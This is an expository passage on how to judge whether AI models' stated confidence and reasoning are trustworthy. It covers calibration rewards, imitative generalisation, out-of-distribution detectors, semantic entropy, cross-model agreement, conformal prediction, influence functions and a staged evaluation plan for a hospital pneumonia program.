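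Part of the disagreement arises because readers use the reasoning for different purposes. If a model writes that a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 has a long side of 13 and a perimeter of 30, anyone can check the calculation, so it doesn't matter whether the model really worked that way. But suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia and cites a shadow on the lung, when it actually used the marker showing which hospital took the X-ray. Even if the shadow is real and the diagnosis is correct, a doctor who believes the explanation will expect the model to work at other hospitals, where it may fail. Faithfulness therefore matters most to people who use the reasoning to decide where a predictor will be reliable. For them, the reasoning is another process whose reliability they have to test, as Kornblith argued about reflection.

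### What reasoning does to confidence

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding them when the final answer is correct. Any confidence that the model states has no effect on this reward, so the training doesn't directly discourage overconfidence. A reward can include confidence as well. Let z be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let c be the stated confidence. One such reward is

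z − (c − z)².

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, 100% confidence gives an average squared-error penalty of 0.4 × 1² = 0.4. Confidence of 60% reduces the average to 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, the lowest possible. The model therefore minimizes its average penalty when its confidence equals its true chance of being right.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared these rewards on Qwen3-8B in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They trained it on mathematics and tested it on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other, mostly factual questions. The table gives accuracy and average calibration error, both in percentage points.

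| Training | Maths: accuracy | Maths: calibration error | Other: accuracy | Other: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.3 | 34.4 | 45.4 | 46.9 |
| Reward for correct answers | 64.2 | 31.5 | 43.9 | 51.5 |
| Reward that also scores confidence | 65.3 | 14.5 | 44.0 | 31.2 |
| The same, after a preparatory stage | 67.2 | 8.6 | 45.7 | 18.2 |

Rewarding only correct answers improved the model's mathematics but left it almost as overconfident as before, and its calibration got worse on unfamiliar tasks. Scoring its confidence reduced calibration error in both areas, without reducing accuracy relative to the correctness-only reward. The remaining error was more than twice as large on the unfamiliar tasks as in mathematics.

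Wang and colleagues trace part of the remaining error to a lack of variety in stated confidence. Before training, the three models they examined stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. This kind of training adjusts a model based on the responses it produces, so a model that rarely states 30% confidence has little chance to learn when 30% would be right. After training with the confidence reward, one model's accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

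The preparatory stage gives the model examples with many levels of confidence. The original model answers each question 50 times. Each answer's confidence target is halfway between the proportion of the 50 that were right and that answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, a right answer gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one gets 0.2. The average target across all 50 answers is then 0.4, which matches the success rate. The model learns confidence from all of the answers but learns reasoning only from the right ones.

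*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used a reward that is algebraically the same as z − (c − z)², but on factual questions. After training, accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%, while calibration error fell from 38.3 percentage points to 4.9. The share of wrong answers in which the model was more than 70% confident fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

Guo and colleagues found that the model already had internal signals related to confidence, and that training improved how it turned them into a stated number. That number is itself a learned association. A model can write out every step towards an answer and then state 80% confidence without giving any evidence for that figure. Readers can check the steps, but they can judge the confidence only by comparing such figures with results, as they would for a model that doesn't reason.

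### Hypotheses that people can judge

Written reasoning usually explains one answer at a time. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed "learning the prior", a way to make the generalisation itself explicit. Beth Barnes explained the idea further in 2021 under the name "imitative generalisation". The method addresses the fact that many functions can fit the same training cases. A network's design and training method determine which function it learns, and so what it predicts for unfamiliar inputs, but people would often choose a different function if they could see the options.

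Suppose a forager photographs 100 mushrooms and puts the ones she suspects of being poisonous on a blue cloth. A network trained on her photographs may learn that a blue cloth means poison. Under imitative generalisation, a computer would instead search for a written hypothesis h that scores highly on

log P(h) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, h).

The first term is how plausible people find the hypothesis before they see the cases. The second is how well people predict each outcome yᵢ from its input xᵢ if they assume the hypothesis is true. People can't judge millions of hypotheses, so models learn to imitate both kinds of judgement. Once the search has found a good hypothesis, people use it to label a sample of the new inputs. A network then learns from those labels to label the rest. The network still generalises, but only to inputs from the same source as the sample, where an ordinary test can measure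 how well it does. The step from the old cases to the new setting depends on the hypothesis, which people can read.

Suppose that "white gills mean poison" leads people to give the true outcomes a typical probability of 0.90, while "a blue cloth means poison" leads them to give 0.92. Over 100 photographs, the cloth hypothesis fits better by a factor of (0.92/0.90)¹⁰⁰, or about 9. If people initially find the gill hypothesis 1,000 times as plausible, it is still favored by about 110 to 1. But over 1,000 photographs, the cloth hypothesis fits billions of times better, which outweighs its initial implausibility.

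A better hypothesis would be "white gills mean poison, and this forager puts suspicious mushrooms on a blue cloth". With it, people can use the cloth to make predictions about her photographs and know to ignore it in anyone else's. The main attraction of the proposal is that a readable hypothesis can explain why a shortcut worked in the training cases, so people can tell when it will stop working.

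The sheet of instructions that helped novices sex chicks is a small example of how much a readable hypothesis can achieve. But what a large network has learned might fill far more text than anyone could read. Christiano suggested replacing the text with a second trained model that answers questions about the hypothesis. People would check its answers with the help of other AI systems, for example by having two systems debate a point or by breaking a hard question into easier ones. The proposal then depends on those methods working, and it again relies on a model whose contents nobody can read in full.

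The search may also find hypotheses that are persuasive but false, because it looks for ones that people rate as plausible. And people may wrongly reject cues that predict well. The signs of infection in newborns that were the opposite of those in adults, for example, would have looked implausible to most people at first. If people reject too many such cues, the readable hypothesis will predict less accurately than an ordinary network, and developers will have a reason to use the network instead.

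Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu returned to imitative generalisation in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report from late 2021. They considered a version in which people adopt the AI system's own model of the world, and argued that it could fail if that model used concepts with no counterpart in human thought. Imitative generalisation is still mainly theoretical, but the pneumonia X-rays would make a good small-scale test. Researchers could use the images from the first two institutions to search for written hypotheses, have radiologists apply the best one to images from the third, and see whether the radiologists do better there than the original network.

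## How can an evaluator detect confidence that outruns the evidence?

An evaluator can rarely tell from a network's weights what evidence supports a prediction, and a model's written reasoning may not describe how it got the answer. Most tests therefore compare confidence with results or look for signs that an input is unfamiliar. Comparing confidence with results can be misleading, though.

### A good average that hides a bad one

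Suppose an evaluator checks 1,000 answers, each of which a model gave with 95% confidence. Of these, 900 concern familiar cases, and the model got 882 right (98%). The other 100 concern new cases, and it got 60 right. Overall, it was right 94.2% of the time, so it looks almost perfectly calibrated. But on the new cases, its confidence was 35 percentage points too high. This barely shows in the overall figure because there are nine times as many familiar cases, and the model was slightly underconfident about them.

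An evaluator should therefore measure calibration separately for cases with different degrees of novelty. The separate figures also help predict how accuracy will change with the mix of familiar and new cases. If half of next year's cases are new and the success rate for each group stays the same, the model's accuracy will fall to 79%, while its stated confidence may still be 95%.

An evaluator can detect large overconfidence with only a few cases. If 95% confidence were justified, four or more errors in ten independent answers would occur about once in a thousand trials, so six right answers out of ten would be strong evidence of overconfidence. Confirming that the confidence is justified takes far more data. By Hoeffding's bound, an evaluator needs about 4,600 cases to estimate accuracy to within two points, and few people have that many labelled cases from a really new setting.

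The evaluator also has to decide what counts as new before looking at the results. Someone who tries 20 unrelated ways of dividing the cases has about a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" failure at the usual 5% level, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Dividing cases by date, place or institution is sensible because most records include them, but the best choice depends on the task. For the drug-binding predictions in *MIRAGE*, it would have been the protein's family.

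This audit requires knowing the right answers. Many other methods try to avoid this by using the model's behaviour to guess which inputs are unfamiliar or which answers are wrong.

### Distance from the training cases

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, its internal representation, on the way to an answer. One common detector measures how far a new input's list, z, lies from those of the training cases. For each label it needs the average list, μ, and a matrix, Σ, that describes how much the lists vary. It then calculates

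(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

for every label and keeps the smallest result. This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to normal variation. With a single number that averages 10 and has a standard deviation of 2, an input at 16 scores (6/2)² = 9. If the standard deviation were 6, the same input would score only 1. The evaluator flags any input that scores above a threshold, such as the score that 95% of familiar inputs stay below.

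The method fails if the representation leaves out whatever is new about the input. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tested it on images of dogs. The distance ranked dogs as less familiar than the known kinds of image only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had not required the network to separate cats from dogs, so it represented them similarly. The forager's weights similarly ignore height, so a detector limited to the features she uses would rate an extraordinarily tall mushroom of ordinary colour as familiar.

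Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the representations of both familiar and new images to find out how well any detector of this type could do. Real detectors can't be trained this way because nobody has the new images in advance. On a difficult set of photographs, the classifier ranked more than 5% of image pairs wrongly, even with representations from the largest network tested, which had learned from internet-scale data. Real detectors did worse, largely because most of a network's features are unrelated to any particular kind of novelty. Keeping only the relevant features improved the Mahalanobis method by more than ten percentage points on average. But the features that helped with one set of new images made the method worse on others, so an evaluator would have to know in advance what kind of new images to expect.

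### Asking the same question several times

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an evaluator can ask the same question repeatedly and see whether the answer changes. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a widely used test. They took ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, putting two answers together if each implied the other. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

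−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. (The standard version weights answers by the probability the model gave them, but simply counting them works about as well.) For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right mutation, G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. If it splits six to four, the entropy is 0.67. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten different ones give 2.30.

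Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 79% of the time. Entropy calculated from the exact wording and a detector trained on labelled examples of the model's mistakes each told the two apart 69% of the time. The trained detector did worse when questions came from a different data set, whereas semantic entropy needs no examples of mistakes.

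The program does raise false alarms. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998, so the program put them in different groups and treated the model as uncertain. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) points to a more general problem with questions that have several valid answers. For example, a model asked ten times to name a mammal might give a different correct answer each time.

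Missed errors are more serious. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch arbitrary errors, and warned that it wouldn't help with mistakes a model makes consistently. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this, counting an error as self-consistent if 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the original wrong one. Wrong answers had higher semantic entropy than right ones 82–92% of the time when the errors varied, but only 36–54% of the time when they were self-consistent. The method can do worse than guessing because an error that never varies has an entropy of about zero, while some right answers vary a little. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so the method misses a larger share of their mistakes.

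In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found the same weakness on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4.1 gave one answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the results, and 48% of those favourite answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of the results, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The larger model was more consistent but no more accurate. Both models date from 2025 and answered without extended reasoning, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

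Reasoning doesn't remove the problem, according to Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Althoubi compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, so that the weights stayed the same, and calculated how often two wrong answers to a question coincide. If n answers are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular answer a, this probability is

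Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1).

Six wrong answers that split four to two give (12 + 2)/30, or 47%. On one set of mathematics problems, the average for the 8-billion-weight model rose from 38% without reasoning to 51% with it, and on GPQA Diamond it rose from 65% to 77%. The average rose in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also made the models right more often, which left fewer errors that could mislead anyone, but when a reasoning model is wrong, asking it again is less likely to reveal the error.

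Althoubi also found that turning reasoning on can reverse the relationship between a model's confidence and its accuracy. With reasoning off, the 8-billion-weight model was more likely to be right when it gave its answer a high probability, but with reasoning on, it was more likely to be wrong. An evaluator who set a threshold for flagging answers in one mode and used it in the other would flag the better answers.

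An evaluator can learn more from a single model by making it consider alternatives. In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a model describe imaginary patients for every diagnosis on a list. Their program gave more probability to the diagnoses whose descriptions were most similar to the real patient's. On published case reports, the resulting uncertainty measure ranked wrong diagnoses as more uncertain than right ones 92% of the time, compared with 58% for a measure based on repeated answers. Uncertainty also stayed high when a case fitted none of the diagnoses on the list. The method still depends on the model's descriptions of each disease, so it can't correct them if they are wrong.

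### Asking other models

An evaluator can also compare several networks trained on the same cases from different random starting points. The networks should agree where the cases settle the answer and may differ elsewhere, because training leaves each one free to generalise in its own way there. But Li and colleagues point out that more training data makes the possible networks more alike, even in their answers to completely new kinds of input. In their experiment, a method that estimated this sort of disagreement became worse at detecting new inputs as the amount of familiar data grew.

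Evaluators usually compare existing models from different developers, because training several large language models for the purpose would be very expensive. Tan and colleagues found that such comparisons can expose repeated errors. Of the questions Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6%. The researchers then trained a small detector to spot errors from a model's internal numbers. When they added the Llama model's internal numbers from processing the same answers, the detector's ranking accuracy on a smaller Qwen model's repeated errors rose from 82.5% to 87.9%.

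Other methods need no labelled errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses a second model to measure how improbable the words in the first model's answer are. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty in 12 of 15 pairs of models. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds disagreement between models to disagreement among one model's repeated answers, but warns that the total will be too low if the models share training data or biases.

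Such sharing seems to be common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't show which one.

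The 9.6% and the 87% are compatible because they measure different things. Tan and colleagues took the questions that one model consistently got wrong and counted how often a second model repeated the error. The Colombian study looked only at models that were wrong, and its multiple-choice format gave them few wrong answers to choose from. A second model may often be right where the first is wrong, yet choose the same wrong answer when it fails. So when two models give incompatible answers, at least one must be wrong, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that both are right.

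### Conformal prediction

Unlike these scores, conformal prediction comes with a guarantee. It replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. It developed from ideas like those in the transductive method of Gammerman and colleagues.

Suppose the forager has her fitted weights and 99 further mushrooms whose labels she knows. She scores each mushroom as 1 minus the probability that the weights assign to its true label, so a high score means a poor prediction. She sorts the scores and finds that the 90th smallest is 0.8. For a new mushroom, she accepts every label that would score 0.8 or less, which means a probability of at least 20%. A mushroom with a 75% chance of being edible gets the set "edible or poisonous", because "poisonous" has a 25% probability and also passes. One with an 85% chance gets the single answer "edible".

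Her sets will contain the true label at least 90% of the time. To see why, add the new mushroom's true score to the other 99. If the order in which she found the 100 mushrooms makes no difference to the probabilities, a condition called exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. (This assumes no ties, which can only raise the success rate.) The new score is no larger than the 90th smallest of the others exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90/100. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the weights work or whether they are any good, but with bad weights many of the sets will contain both labels and so be useless.

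The 90% is an average over both new mushrooms and possible batches of 99. The long-run rate for a particular batch will typically be within about three points of 90%. More importantly, the average can conceal the same failure as in the audit. If nine mushrooms in ten are familiar, sets that succeed for 94% of the familiar ones and 54% of the rest still succeed 90% of the time. The forager can set a separate threshold for unfamiliar mushrooms, but she needs labelled examples of them to do so.

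Exchangeability also fails when she crosses the border. The poisonous lookalike there gets the same probabilities as the edible species at home, so her prediction set may contain only "edible". Conformal prediction turns a score into a reliable success rate only for new cases from the same source. It can reveal that the source has changed only if she keeps checking labels and notices that her sets miss the true label more than one time in ten.

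### Questions without answers and altered problems

An evaluator can also write questions for which any confident answer is wrong, such as when the railway station opened in an invented town. The evaluator doesn't need to look up the answer, and the model can't have learned it. The test should include similar questions about real towns, because otherwise a model that declined to answer anything would get a perfect score.

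A model may pass this test only because it recognises that a name is unfamiliar. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it decline to answer by default, and features for familiar names that suppress them. The model declined to answer a question about an invented person, Michael Batkin. But when asked for a paper by the real AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he hadn't written. The evaluator should therefore also ask about unrecorded details of real people and places.

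An evaluator can find a different weakness by altering familiar problems. Some changes should not affect the answer, such as reordering the options in a multiple-choice question. Althoubi reports that when Ding did this, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. So part of the apparent confidence came from an option's position rather than its content. Other changes should alter the answer, as when Lin and colleagues subtracted a variable in an equation, or Masters and colleagues changed a protein's pocket so that a drug should no longer fit.

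An evaluator can alter a familiar problem and compare the model's confidence with its accuracy before and after the change. If accuracy falls from 95% to 60% while confidence stays at 95%, the confidence depends on how familiar the problem looks. If both fall together, confidence reflects the added difficulty. A fall in accuracy alone doesn't prove that the model had memorised the original, because the alteration may have made the problem harder for any method. Published alterations also become less useful once developers train on them. The evaluator has to estimate separately how often such changes will occur in real use.

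### Questions about the future

Questions about future events avoid one common flaw in tests, because a model can't have memorised answers that didn't exist when its training ended. The forecasting website Metaculus runs contests in which AI bots and professional forecasters give probabilities for the same events. In the summer 2026 round, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

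For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. A lead of 0.26 points is about the difference between 60% and 60.16%. Luck could easily have produced that lead (p = 0.935), though this doesn't prove the teams were equally good. The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In 2026, four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, so adding more forecasters didn't help by itself.

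These bots may search for news and reason before they answer, so the contest doesn't test learned associations alone. An evaluator could isolate them by giving the same model the same questions with search and reasoning switched off. The score also combines calibration with knowledge. To check calibration, the evaluator has to group the forecasts by confidence and see whether, for example, events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time.

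Future events can also closely resemble past ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* separates questions drawn from regular data series, such as share prices, from questions drawn from prediction markets. Past frequencies are a good guide to the data questions, while the market questions more often concern one-off events. In preliminary results on the data questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. On the market questions, only two did, one from Cassi AI and one anonymous. The institute collected the human forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them, which makes the comparison less certain. Still, an evaluator should report the two kinds separately, for the same reason as in the audit.

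### Tracing an answer to its sources

If the training data still exist, an evaluator can use influence functions to investigate which documents an answer depends on. These functions estimate how much the answer's probability would change if a document had counted slightly more in training. Like the tangent kernel in Domingos's formula, they compare how the document would move the weights with how the weights would have to move to make the answer more likely. They start from the finished network instead of following all of training, which makes them practical but approximate.

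Ruis and colleagues applied this method to two language models and five million training documents in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). The most influential documents often contained the answers to factual questions but rarely the answers to mathematical ones. For mathematical questions, the same documents tended to influence the models' answers to many questions of one type, often because they showed how to carry out the calculation. This suggests that the models had learned something more general than a list of answers. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, is simpler and much faster. It searches the full training data of the institute's open models for long passages that match a response word for word.

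These tools can recover some of the weight of evidence that training discards. 95% confidence in a medical claim is hard to justify if its only support is one anonymous forum post. If the support is a dozen clinical trials, the evaluator can read them. But most developers don't publish their training data. Five million documents are a small sample of what a large model learns from, so finding no support among them doesn't show that there was none. A matching passage may not have caused the answer, and the real source may have worded the fact differently. Accurate sources can also mislead outside the setting they describe, as documents about the forager's home species could when she forages abroad.

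### Why no detector is enough

A better detector may not remove these blind spots. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that no algorithm trained only on familiar cases can learn to detect new ones in every possible situation. Learning here means getting ever closer to the best available detector as the training data grow.

Overlap between familiar and new cases is one obstacle to detection. Suppose most brown mushrooms in one country belong to a new species, while in another country hardly any do. A forager should reject brown mushrooms in the first country and accept them in the second. Her notebook from home is the same in both, so any rule she derives from it must be wrong in one of them. Fang and colleagues show that detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. They also identify conditions that favour detection, such as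 when new images clearly differ from familiar ones in both subject and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that such results are too pessimistic. A strict definition of learning requires that one fixed amount of data be enough for every problem under consideration. If the amount can vary with the problem, several cases that were impossible to learn become learnable. However, an evaluator may have no way of knowing how much data a particular problem requires.

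Li and colleagues raise the more basic objection that common detectors don't test whether an input came from a different source than the training data. Measuring distance shows whether a network represents an input in an unusual way, and low confidence shows that the network can't decide between the labels it knows. A familiar photograph of a desk may produce low confidence because two labels fit it. When Li and colleagues set thresholds that let 95% of familiar images through, detectors based on confidence also let through more than 60% of new ones, on average.

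Estimating directly how common an input is among the training cases doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose some measurement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for familiar mushrooms and on 2 for new ones. Measurements of −2 and 2 are equally rare among familiar mushrooms. But 2 is about seven times as common among new mushrooms, while −2 is about 400 times as common among familiar ones. A detector can treat these two measurements differently only if it has information about new mushrooms.

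Developers can supply such information by training on examples of strange inputs, but it may not transfer to other strange inputs. Li and colleagues taught a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and to put cups and skyscrapers in a third class for everything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The training can also reduce accuracy. When they taught another network to be unsure about a large collection of unfamiliar images, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones fell by more than 10%.

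Novel cases are hardest to test for when no one has thought of them. Evaluators choose the groups in an audit and the changes to a problem, so an evaluator who has never heard of a poisonous lookalike won't include it. Asking outsiders to suggest cases helps, as does hiding whole categories from the people who build the detector. Evaluators can also use Turing's method for unseen observations to estimate roughly how much remains undiscovered. If an evaluator has logged 200 failures and 30 of them are each the only example of its type, the chance that the next failure will be of a new type is about 30/200, or 15%. The estimate assumes that failures keep coming from the same source, and it doesn't show what the new type will be.

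### Putting the tests in order

A hospital that wants to use a pneumonia program trained elsewhere, for example, should begin with the audit, because the other tests are hard to interpret without some known successes and failures. The evaluator needs several hundred of the hospital's own X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, grouped by scanner, ward and year. If the program's confidence matches its accuracy in a group, doctors can provisionally accept its probabilities for similar patients. They should disregard its stated confidence in the other groups, even if the overall figure looks good.

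The evaluator should then alter some of the X-rays, because a program can pass the audit by using a shortcut. For example, covering the marker that a technician placed in the picture shouldn't change the diagnosis. If it does, the audit result holds only while the marker keeps appearing with the disease, and the hospital shouldn't expect it to hold at another site. For a language model, the evaluator would add questions about invented things and about events after its training.

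She can use these results to choose a detector by checking whether distance, or disagreement with a second program, would have flagged the errors she now knows about. An alarm justifies sending the X-ray to a radiologist, though it doesn't show that the program is wrong. The absence of an alarm shouldn't raise confidence above the accuracy the audit found.

If future patients will resemble those in the audit, she can set aside some of the confirmed cases for conformal prediction. The hospital can then claim a success rate over many patients, but not for each patient or every group of patients. Tracing a prediction to its training cases takes more work and requires the developer's help, so she might reserve it for serious errors. If an error depends on mislabelled X-rays, the developer can correct the labels and retrain the program.

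The hospital also has to keep confirming the diagnoses of a random sample of patients once the program is in use, including patients about whom the program was certain. It can detect a change in the relation between X-rays and disease only from confirmed diagnoses. If accuracy falls among predictions made with 95% confidence, doctors should stop relying on that figure until the evaluator has repeated the audit with new cases.
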